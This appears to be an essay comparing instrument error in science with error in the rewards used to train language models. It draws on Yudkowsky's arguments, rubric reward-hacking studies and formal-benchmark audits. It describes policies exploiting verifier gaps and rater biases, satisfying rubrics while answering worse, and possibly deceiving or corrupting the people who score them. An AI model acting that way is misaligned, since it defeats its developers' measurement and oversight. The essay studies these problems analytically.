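# Instrument Error and Theory-Laden Observation in Science as an Analogy for Reward Measurement

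## Instruments, rewards and the claim that reality corrects beliefs

Scientists seldom directly observe the quantities they care about. They rely on instruments that can err, and they interpret the readings using theories that can be false. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its meaning or credibility depends on theoretical assumptions being true. AI developers face a similar problem. Much of a modern language model's behaviour comes from training by reward, in which a procedure scores the model's outputs and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is meant to measure how well an output serves the developers' purpose, but it can be wrong.

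The comparison bears on a long-running dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers hold that training reliably corrects an AI system's false beliefs but not its goals, because mistaken predictions lead to failure and mistaken values do not. If they are right, AI systems could become extremely capable while pursuing the wrong goals. Judging this claim requires understanding how beliefs get corrected in practice, a question scientists were considering long before language models existed.

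### Readings and errors

An instrument, in the broad sense, is anything that turns a state of the world into a reading, such as a thermometer, a particle detector, a suite of software tests or a person who grades essays. The target quantity is what the reading should report. Specialists in measurement call it the measurand. The standard vocabulary of the field, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines it in entry *2.3 measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement". The newer wording allows for the common situation in which an instrument responds to a different quantity from the one its user has in mind.

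A weather station's thermometer, for example, is meant to measure air temperature, but its sensor responds to its own temperature, which sunlight can raise. ISO (2007) quotes the World Meteorological Organization's explanation that radiation passes through air without appreciably warming it, whereas an exposed thermometer can absorb a good deal. Weather stations shade their sensors to reduce this error, but Utah State University's *Comparison of Thermistor Shield Types* notes that even shaded sensors read high when the sun is bright and the wind is low. ISO warns of errors of up to 5 degrees inside a screen.

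Suppose that the air is at 20 °C on a bright, still afternoon, that the shaded sensor reads 2 degrees high on average, and that single readings scatter around that average by about half a degree. Each reading is then

reading = 20 + 2 + *e*,

where *e* differs from one reading to the next. The scatter *e* is random error, which JCGM defines as the component that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, with an average that metrologists generally assume to be zero. The 2 degrees are systematic error, or bias: the component that, in JCGM's definition, stays constant or varies in a predictable way. If the observer averages a hundred independent readings, the typical random error of the average shrinks by a factor of ten, to 0.05 degrees. The systematic error does not shrink at all. The average settles at about 22, and the observer is now very sure of a wrong number.

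Systematic error can vary with features of the case. This sensor may be accurate at night and 2 degrees out at noon, because its error depends on the sun and the wind. An observer who knows the pattern can subtract it, but the readings themselves give little help in finding it, since a hundred wrong readings clustered tightly around 22 look just like a hundred good readings of air at 22. The University of Tartu's teaching material on measurement gives the general rule that estimating systematic effects requires a reference value, while estimating random effects does not.

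### How training by reward works

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. A loss function expresses the gap between the prediction and the actual text as a number, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce that number. Through this process, the model learns a great deal about the world and how people write.

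Training by reward comes next and runs in a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and produces several outputs. An instrument scores each one. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less probable. In a common version, output *i*'s contribution to the update is proportional to *r*ᵢ − *r̄*, where *r*ᵢ is its score and *r̄* is the average score on that task. The calculation does not include whether the output deserved its score. If a worthless answer receives 1 while the others receive 0, the algorithm makes similar answers more probable, just as it would for a good answer with the same score.

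The intended reward is the score an output deserves given the designers' purpose, and the observed reward is the score the pipeline gives it. The intended reward corresponds to the air temperature and the observed reward to the thermometer reading, so the difference between them is measurement error, which has a random and a systematic component.

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as drafting a tactful letter, developers commonly start from human preferences. People look at two outputs and choose the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every output a number *s*, and in the standard formulation the predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

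1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a probability of about 88 percent that the rater prefers the higher-scoring output. The reward model can score millions of outputs that no person reads, but it puts two instruments in series. The rater's choice measures the output's quality, and the reward model's score estimates the rater's choice. Errors from the first stage pass into the second, which adds some of its own. Developers also use a judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, in place of the human rater or alongside one.

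Where right answers exist, developers can use a verifier, a program or model that marks an output right or wrong. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives several examples in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). A chess simulator detects checkmate, so a chess program can play itself indefinitely with the winner always identified. The proof assistant Lean checks whether a formal proof is correct. A programming problem can come with tests that the code has to pass.

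Byrnes describes all of these as sources of perfect judgement, and for chess that is fair. Lean judges perfectly whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician usually also needs to know whether that statement expresses the intended theorem, which Lean doesn't check. Software tests leave a wider gap between what is checked and what is wanted. If a test suite checks a sorting program on only three lists, a program that merely stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one will pass. That is a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a right output that the verifier rejects, as when an answer checker expects "1/2" and rejects "0.5". Both errors are systematic, so running the verifier again on the same case repeats the mistake.

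### The argument that reality hits back

The best-known statement of the contrast between beliefs and goals is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes an edition of the list with a newer introduction.

Yudkowsky's point 21 contrasts beliefs with goals. Questions about what the world is like have roughly one set of right answers. When a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, "reality hits back", in Yudkowsky's phrase. The predictive loss rises, and gradient descent repairs the belief or the faulty habit of inference behind it. Goals have no such single answer, since a great many different goals are coherent. A system can behave just as its designers want in the cases they test while pursuing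 a goal that diverges badly from theirs across a wider range. The loss doesn't rise in the meantime, so gradient descent doesn't correct the goal.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with human evolution. Natural selection shaped hominids only to pass on their genes. Once humans could reason in general ways, they became able to land on the Moon, but their motives stopped tracking reproduction, as the invention of contraception suggests. He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, the match between a system's goals and those its designers intended. Byrnes, who shares much of the worry, thinks evolution differs too much from how advanced AI will probably be trained to support detailed lessons.

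Point 21 would stand even if every score in training were accurate, because it concerns what accurate scores on a limited set of cases leave undecided. In point 18 of MIRI's edition, Yudkowsky denies that the scores are accurate in the first place. He says that no reward signal gives a reliable ground truth about whether an output is aligned. A policy can get a high score by doing what the designers wanted, or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who produce the score. The score is the same in both cases, much as a thermometer shows the same rise whether the room has warmed up or somebody is holding the bulb.

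According to point 20, human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", or systematic. A learner that models their ratings well will therefore also model their errors. If raters favour confident answers whether or not the answers are correct, the best predictor of their choices gives confidence its own bonus, and more ratings only make the estimate of that bonus more precise. As with the 2-degree error, more data bring the reward model closer to the target plus the bias.

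The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that such errors matter on the training cases themselves, not only in unusual situations far from them. An aligned system would probably not tell its graders everything they most wanted to hear, and its behaviour would differ in many small ways from what they naively expect of it. Graders who do not recognise good behaviour will select against it. In verifier terms, they produce false negatives for the behaviour they want and false positives for a flattering imitation of it.

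These are arguments that errors exist and have a pattern. Yudkowsky's list contains no estimate of how large the errors are in any actual pipeline or how many of them a careful developer could find and remove, though both matter a good deal.

### Does the loss function hit back too?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI restated the contrast in an online exchange, in terms of what a system learns without developers aiming for it specifically. A defect of reasoning that prevents a system from learning biochemistry will probably impair its economics and astrophysics too, so pressure to predict well in any one of these fields tends to remove a defect that affects them all. The system also learns to understand human morality this way, as part of psychology, but it does not learn to care about human welfare, because caring less about people does not make its predictions about the stars any worse. Developers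 therefore have to aim at the right goals directly, which becomes harder as those goals become more complicated.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied that this holds only if developers choose to measure nothing but predictions, because a loss function corrects whatever it scores. If half of the examples in training and in each later test reward doing the right thing, then a wrong preference is penalized as much as a false belief, and training should remove both.

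Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose designers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it instead acquires the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and believes that making diamond will serve that goal, perhaps because it has inferred that its programmers want diamond. It then behaves in training just as the intended system would, so the scores don't favour the intended goal over the accidental one. Bensinger added that abilities tend to develop together, whereas a system with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half. 1a3orn disputed this claim about values, arguing that feedback becomes more detailed as a learner improves. A model that has learned not to lie, but not the exceptions people make, will therefore lose reward on the exceptional cases until it learns those too.

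1a3orn is right about the mechanics. Gradient descent does the same arithmetic whether a number came from a failed prediction or from a disapproving rater. But the reply only establishes that training corrects a system towards the observed reward, which matches the reward the designers intended only as well as the instrument measures it. There is some reason to hope for a good instrument. Byrnes summarises Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope's case for optimism, which is that people find it much easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against one, so human judgements may remain useful guides to a system that can do far more than its raters can. Point 20 is the obvious worry about this, since an easy judgement can still be biased.

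The diamond case raises a different difficulty. Two goals can lead to the same outputs in every case so far, and scoring those outputs more accurately would not tell the goals apart. Scientists face something similar when two theories agree on every observation so far, and they respond by looking for an experiment on which the theories disagree. Designers can try to construct a situation in which pursuing diamond and pursuing digits of pi would lead to different outputs, but they have to think of that situation first.

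Even so, part of Bensinger's asymmetry still holds. A system that acts on a false belief will tend to fail at what it is trying to do, which gives it a reason to fix the belief whatever its goals are. But a system with the wrong goal may succeed completely by its own standard, so someone else has to notice the problem and be able to do something about it.

### Reality's verdicts come through instruments as well

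As Byrnes spells it out, the pessimistic case assumes that the universe provides "infinite perfect ground truth" about which claims are true and which plans work, but none about what is good or bad. Read literally, the first half of that describes no science that anyone has practised. If the afternoon sun heats an observer's thermometer so that it wrongly shows an air temperature of 22 degrees, it will show 22 again a minute later. She will find the mistake if she owns a better-shielded sensor, or if she knows enough about radiation to distrust the one she has. Byrnes himself lists self-consistency and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, alongside experiments as the things that prove ideas true, and neither is an observation of the world. He also holds that most intellectual progress combines new outside evidence with what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas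 hang together that can improve without any ground truth to check it against.

In pretraining, a language model's beliefs are also corrected against a source with systematic errors. The loss compares the model's predictions with text that people wrote, so where people commonly repeat a misconception, predicting it lowers the loss. The model may still work out the truth if enough of the remaining text reveals the mistake.

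A defender of Yudkowsky could appeal to consequences. A bridge built on a false belief about steel will collapse whatever the strain gauges showed. This does support the claim that reality corrects beliefs, though less than it first appears to. The collapse shows that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the steel, the load estimate or the workmanship. Bad goals also have consequences, which the people affected are likely to notice. Yudkowsky answers this in an earlier point of MIRI's list, where he argues that science normally has unlimited retries, but a sufficiently powerful misaligned system would leave nobody to learn from the error. That is a serious argument, but it is about whether people survive their mistakes long enough to correct them, and it does not require reality to give a perfect signal about beliefs.

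Signals about facts and signals about values are both flawed, but they may differ in how easily an inquirer can find and remove the flaws. Metrologists can often check an instrument against known values and against other instruments that fail in different ways. It is much less clear whether designers have similar checks for intended reward. Training also pushes a policy towards outputs that its scorer overrates, even if the policy has no intention to deceive, whereas air temperature does not drift towards conditions in which a sensor reads high.

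The table below pairs the parts of a scientific measurement with the parts of a training pipeline. The match is loosest in the last row, because a scientist takes a reading and revises her own belief, whereas training revises the policy to serve the designers' purpose.

| In science | In a training pipeline |
|---|---|
| Target quantity, such as air temperature | Intended reward |
| Instrument, such as a thermometer | Human rater, reward model, verifier or judge |
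| Reading | Observed reward |
| Random error, such as scatter between readings | Chance variation, such as a rater's lapse of attention |
| Systematic error, such as heating by the sun | Patterned error, such as a taste for confident answers or a gap in a test suite |
| Belief that the scientist revises after the reading | Policy that the algorithm adjusts after the score |

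## State what is being measured and what theory the reading depends on

The owner of the sun-heated thermometer reads 22 degrees and concludes that the air is at 22 degrees because she assumes, perhaps without realizing it, that the sensor and the air are at the same temperature. If that assumption is false, her reading is poor evidence about the air. A developer who scores mathematics by comparing answers with an answer key also assumes that a correct final answer is what she wants, or at least a good sign of it. To judge either reading, one has to know what it is meant to measure and what must be true for it to do so.

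### How theory enters an observation

The philosopher Norwood Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is theory-laden, and Thomas Kuhn developed the idea in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The logical empiricists, an earlier school, had hoped to base science on observation reports that people could accept whatever theory they held, but that basis is less secure if theory influences the reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) separates several claims that people tend to conflate under the term "theory-laden".

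Theory can affect what observers notice. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began studying how drops of liquid splash by lighting them with a strobe and drawing the afterimages. His drawings were neat, with evenly spaced rays, but the photographs he began taking in 1894 showed irregular splats. He went back through his drawings and found that he had recorded lopsided splashes all along and dismissed them as accidents. The psychologists Bruner and Postman found something similar with playing cards. People who briefly saw a black four of hearts reported a red one. But they described the card correctly after enough exposures, and Worthington saw his mistake once he had photographs, so this kind of influence is often fairly easy to undo.

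Theory also affects what the words in a report mean. Joseph Priestley tested a gas by adding "nitrous air" to a sample held over water and noting how far the water level changed. He thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Antoine Lavoisier later rejected phlogiston and thought the same change measured free oxygen. Yet the two men reported the same water levels, and each could use the other's numbers.

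Most importantly for rewards, a reading counts as evidence of something only because a theory connects the two. A brain scanner picks up radio signals from protons in the blood. Researchers use the signals to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, then use the oxygen level to estimate how active the nearby neurons are. If blood flow did not follow neural activity in roughly the way they assume, the coloured picture would show something other than brain activity.

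Kuhn, Hanson and others worried that scientists who rely on a theory to produce evidence cannot then use that evidence to test the theory. This is a danger only when assuming the theory guarantees the result. Robert Millikan assumed that all electrons carry the same charge when he designed his oil-drop experiment, but his measurements could still have failed to converge on a single value. Physicists at the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors use models based on general relativity to extract a signal from their data. They then run two checks that general relativity could fail: whether the remaining data look like noise, and whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal imply the same properties for its source.

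The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that dependence on theory is unavoidable, and questions whether it does any harm if the assumptions are correct. For example, a number in a notebook is no use to a doctor who lacks the background knowledge to recognise it as a patient's temperature. That seems right, but a reading looks the same whether or not the assumptions behind it hold. The early history of the thermometer is a good example of what scientists can do when they can't check those assumptions directly.

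### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes set out the problem as Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes it in his 2004 book of that name. A maker marks a glass tube 0 where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and divides the distance between the marks into equal degrees. Thermometers filled with different liquids then agree at both ends, since the maker has forced them to, but they disagree in between:

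| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal divisions are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount with every degree, which can be true of at most one of these three liquids. Checking this by plotting each liquid's volume against temperature requires a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. An observer uses a law *X* = *f*(*Y*) to infer a hidden quantity *X* from a visible quantity *Y*, but to test the law she needs values of *X*, which she can get only through the law itself.

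In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test of thermometer fluids in which he mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. At a calculated temperature of 40, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol 33.7 and the water 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the best of the three. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each additional degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that mixtures are hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they are cooler. They would have needed a thermometer already known to be accurate to settle the dispute.

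In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures because the glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When Regnault's air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, this did not prove that the air thermometer was correct, only that it was more consistent than its rivals.

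Regnault's test, which he called comparability, still relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which states that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experiment can prove this principle, but almost everyone accepts it, and it doesn't depend on how heat works. De Luc's method was reliable only if his theory of heat was, whereas Dalton and Haüy could both have accepted Regnault's results. The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues more generally that, in an important sense, certifying a quantity as measurable comes before theorising about it, and Regnault's work fits that description quite well.

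The test can also fail to give an answer. Comparability could not have decided between two types of thermometer that were each perfectly consistent but disagreed with each other, and Regnault was lucky not to encounter such a pair.

### Improving a standard from a flawed start

Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, the same kind of instrument he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. According to NYU's notes, this was legitimate because the tubes held so little air that a moderate error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and because the final test was whether complete air thermometers agreed with one another, however he had obtained their readings.

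In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, inquirers start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn something, and use what they have learned to improve the standard. NYU's notes on the later chapters of his book illustrate this with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced when he wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of fluids. The temperature of the vessel he mixed them in altered the result. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find out. Chang suggests beginning with a guess, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating.

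Suppose that the mixture would settle at 60 degrees in the absence of any vessel, and that the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total capacity to hold heat. The experimenter starts with the vessel at 50. The result is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59.

With the vessel at 59, the next result is 59.9, and the one after that 59.99. Each round removes nine-tenths of the remaining error, although the experimenter began with a wrong answer and never knew the right one.

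Now suppose the thermometer reads 2 degrees high. The experimenter uses it for both the vessel and the mixture, so the procedure still brings them to the same temperature, and the readings settle just as neatly at 62. Iteration has removed the error caused by the difference between vessel and mixture, but not the error that affects both readings equally.

Thermometry as a whole developed by similar steps. People first judged heat by touch. They then noticed that fluids expand when things feel warmer, and built thermoscopes, instruments that show which of two things is hotter without giving a number. People at first trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with sensation, but soon used them to correct it. For example, caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but thermoscopes show that they are colder.

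All this produces agreement among instruments, which might not be the same as truth. Chang accepts much of this objection. Since nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself, he holds that scientific progress that people can assess "cannot mean closer approach to the truth" and must instead mean gains in qualities they can recognise, such as consistency, precision and scope.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, agrees that measurement develops through such loops but denies that the results are only a matter of coherence. One argument concerns precision. Scientists can redraw the boundaries of a classification that runs into trouble, as they did when they decided whether Pluto was a planet, but they can't redraw the distance between 99 and 101. Repeated readings come closer together only if what is being measured is stable, and no convention can make it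 stable. The other argument is that methods resting on different theories come to agree. Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. Millikan obtained it from the charge on oil drops, where the same jittering was a nuisance. Early estimates from different methods often agreed only in order of magnitude, but by 2014 physicists had the constant to nine significant figures. Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal "fixed points", stable features of the world that would survive even a complete change in theories about them.

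This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that scientists simply arrange to agree. The argument from precision is its weaker half, since the sensor in the sun gives very repeatable readings of its own temperature. Agreement between methods with different assumptions is harder to dismiss, but it shows that there is something stable to measure and leaves open whether that is the quantity the inquirer had in mind. This distinction hardly matters for Avogadro's constant, but it matters a great deal for rewards, because the length of an answer is also a stable quantity that everyone can measure precisely, and few developers want to maximise it.

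### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

Developers usually turn their purpose into an explicit criterion, such as "the final answer matches the key", and then build an instrument to apply it. Let the specified reward be the score that a faultless application of the criterion would give. The error in an observed reward then has two parts:

observed − intended = (observed − specified) + (specified − intended).

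The first bracket is instrument error, where the checker misapplies the criterion. The second is specification error, where the criterion differs from what the developers want.

A model asked to simplify 16/64 strikes out both sixes and writes 1/4. The answer key also has 1/4, so the output receives a reward of 1. Another model reasons properly and writes "0.25", but a crude checker gives it a reward of 0. The second case is clearly an instrument error, since the criterion was equality and 0.25 equals 1/4. Whether the first case is also an error depends on what the developers are trying to measure. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that equating the intended reward with a correct final answer is "already a choice". If the developers intend to reward valid reasoning, the checker has rewarded a wrong output.

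The right answer is enough for someone who needs only this one fraction. But training also makes the method more probable, and the same method turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong. Developers who want a model to handle new problems therefore have good reason to care how it reached the old answers. The survey describes a benchmark where models had to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. Models trained with rewards of this type often listed the labels without finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

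The natural remedy is to score the reasoning too, and developers have trained process reward models to grade individual steps. But in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, 43 percent of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses, so the grader had been rewarding wording as well as logic. A criterion closer to the developers' purpose can be harder to apply, so a developer may replace specification error with instrument error.

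A process reward model also has no written criterion to inspect. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, discusses the same difficulty in scientific instruments that learn from data. Engineers traditionally design an instrument around a physical model of how it works. In a learned instrument, the training data and modelling choices help determine what it measures, and two instruments that supposedly measure the same quantity can differ systematically. The reading still depends on a theory, but that theory is spread over a dataset and millions of parameters, and the instrument's users may have no clear idea of what it is.

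### A perfect checker and the wrong theorem

Instrument error in formal mathematics is about as small as it ever gets, because Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each proof, is extremely reliable. Most defects arise earlier, when somebody translates a problem from ordinary mathematical language into a formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of such statements and their circulating variants, about 10,000 problems in all.

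The audit's automated tools flagged 4,833 possible defects and, for 398 of them, produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuously true. The audit counted several versions of the same collection separately, and one collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398, so these figures are not error rates. But they show that the problem is common enough to matter.

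Some of the defects are omissions. One problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version leaves out those cases. Other defects come from Lean's conventions. In Lean's natural numbers 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula that involves subtraction can change its meaning unnoticed. Another statement assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than a given one, although by Lean's definition it trivially did. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the mathematics. An AI system called Aristotle resolved a formal version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list that was weaker than the problem Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

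Errors of this sort can raise or lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 defective problems that were impossible as written and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. When a formal statement is weaker than the original problem, provers score too high instead. The two effects can partly cancel within a single benchmark, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that the benchmark is free of these errors.

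Lean has also had instrument errors. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug allowed one command to report success on a proof that the kernel had not properly verified, and at least three proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers fixed the bug. No improvement to Lean could have fixed the error in Problem 124, because Lean had correctly checked the proof it was given. Someone had to compare the formal statement with what Erdős meant. Language models can help with this. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the mismatches, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct, so people still had to check them.

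### A better judge and a poor rubric

Mathematicians know what they intend to prove, but developers have a much less definite idea of what they want from a model's answer to a medical question. They often break that idea down into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment that separates the two kinds of error. They trained the same small language model on medical questions, once with a weak judge and once with a much stronger one. A panel of three leading models not used in training then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Because the criteria were identical, any disagreement between a judge and the panel was instrument error, assuming the panel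 can be trusted.

The researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, according to its judge, and measured the share of these successes that the whole panel rejected. During training, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one.

They then looked for specification error by asking the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. The model trained with the strong judge won on 85.8 percent of questions when the panel used the rubric, but the original model won on 78.4 percent when the panel just judged which answer was better. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

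The rubrics suggest an explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They compared the panel with human experts on individual criteria, but the overall preferences came from language models, which may have their own bias, perhaps towards brevity. The stronger judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality, but it could not penalise faults that the rubric left out.

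*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result from clinical consultations but explains it differently. After training, answers covered a larger share of the rubric but were less appropriate, on separate criteria from physicians, than the untrained model's answers. According to the paper, the medical criteria were sound but should not have been added together. Suppose that advice to call an ambulance is worth 5 points and five minor suggestions are worth 1 point each. An answer that makes all five suggestions but omits the ambulance scores the same as one that only tells the patient to call it. In one real response, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The two explanations are compatible, and both concern the rubric designers' assumptions about what makes medical advice good. Correcting for a judge's known error rates would not change those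 assumptions.

### Can rubrics improve the way thermometers did?

Several recent methods revise the rubric during training, partly for practical reasons. *RARE* (2026) shows that as a policy improves, more and more of the original criteria give full credit to all eight of its sampled outputs. Such a criterion can no longer distinguish better outputs from worse ones, much like a thermometer whose liquid has reached the top of the tube. Other methods update both the rubric and the judge. Rubric-ARM, a comparison method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), improves the rubric writer and the judge in turn, using labels that record which of two outputs is preferable.

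This resembles epistemic iteration. Developers begin with a standard they know is flawed and use its results to write a better one. But they need some way to tell whether a revision is an improvement. It is not enough that a new criterion distinguishes between outputs, because it may be separating eight answers by their length.

The methods differ in what they use as a check. Rubric-ARM uses preference labels. *RARE* tests individual rubric revisions by training two copies of a policy from the same starting point for 20 steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new, and comparing them on fixed metrics that neither rubric controls. The new rubric did better at all three points tested. *EvoRubrics* (2026) lets a rubric generator and a policy develop against each other "even without external supervision", although it afterwards measures the gains on outside benchmarks. The vessel example,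 in which the mixture settled at 62, suggests how such a closed loop could fail. If the generator and the policy both treat thoroughness as quality, further rounds may bring them into closer agreement without exposing the mistake.

Developers can apply Regnault's test more directly by checking whether instruments of the same type agree about the same output. Some widely used checkers fail this test. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which two configurations of a single software library disagreed on 49.9 percent of a set of answers that were all mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. Developers can conclude that something is wrong with the library without knowing anything else about the intended reward, just as Regnault could reject mercury thermometers without knowing the temperature.

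A reward model gives each output a single score, so no set of scores can fit the choices of raters who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A developer who found such a cycle would have evidence against the principle of single value itself, because it would suggest that "quality" is not one quantity for these outputs and these raters. This was never a serious possibility for temperature, but it is for tactful letters, and even more so for moral terms such as "fair".

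Passing these tests would show that an instrument measures something consistently. But in the medical experiment, the same panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't. Regnault's test is inconclusive in cases much like this, and making either method more consistent would not resolve the disagreement. The separate physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are more useful here because they bring in a different view of what medical advice is for. These criteria are also a specification, and other doctors might find fault with them. But a physician can object that the advice to call an ambulance belongs in the first line, and a rubric generator and a judge that both favor thorough answers are unlikely to raise that objection.

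## Calibrate the instrument against known cases

Regnault's test of agreement cannot reveal an error that all thermometers of one type share. To find such an error, a researcher needs cases whose values she knows by other means. To calibrate an instrument, she compares its readings with those known values and corrects for the difference.

Suppose a technician calibrates a cheap thermometer. She chooses her reference cases by setting a stirred water bath to 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees according to a trusted laboratory thermometer. At these points the cheap thermometer reads 0.4, 10.6, 20.8, 31.0 and 41.2. The difference grows steadily, so she models it with a straight line:

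reading = 1.02 × temperature + 0.4.

To correct a later reading, she solves the equation for temperature. A reading of 25.9 gives a temperature of (25.9 − 0.4) / 1.02 = 25.0 degrees. She then states the remaining uncertainty. If the laboratory thermometer is uncertain by 0.1 degrees and the cheap one's readings scatter by another 0.1, the corrected value is uncertain by about √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14 degrees. She calibrates again when something changes that could affect the readings, such as the age of the sensor.

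Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, describes the goal of calibration as a reliable function from the number on the display to a claim about the object. The function must also hold outside the reference set, because the instrument will be used on objects whose values are unknown. The technician's straight line is therefore a theory about her thermometer, and it can fail in conditions she did not test. It would not help the weather observer whose sensor reads 2 degrees high in the afternoon sun, because the technician's water bath was not in sunlight.

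Jalloh is particularly concerned with new instruments that have a wider range than the old ones. A new instrument may agree with the old one wherever both work but go wrong where only the new one works, so nobody sees the error. The two may not even measure the same quantity. The philosopher Eran Tal holds that experimenters have to assume that both instruments measure the same quantity before they can look for errors. Jalloh thinks that physicists can sometimes test this assumption by checking that both sides of their equations have the same dimensions, and describes how Percy Bridgman's high-pressure experiments used such an analysis to find and remove a systematic error. Passing the test doesn't prove that two quantities are the same, because different quantities, such as energy and torque, can have the same dimensions. The test helps even less with rewards, because a score of 1 or 0 has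 no dimensions to check.

### Weber's detector and the experimenter's regress

Calibration becomes contentious when there is no known case of what the instrument is meant to detect. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that general relativity predicts. His detectors were aluminium cylinders, typically about 1.5 metres long, that a passing wave should set ringing at around 1,660 hertz. Heat makes such a bar vibrate constantly, so Weber looked for moments when the vibrations of two distant bars suddenly increased at the same time. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing.

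The sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. But to learn whether a detector is good, they have to see whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. Weber could fault his rivals' detectors for missing the waves, and they could fault his for finding them. Another experiment would not settle the matter, because physicists would have to decide whether it was competent too. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, summarises Collins as arguing that calibration alone cannot validate the results, and that the circle is broken by an agreement "essentially external to experimental procedures".

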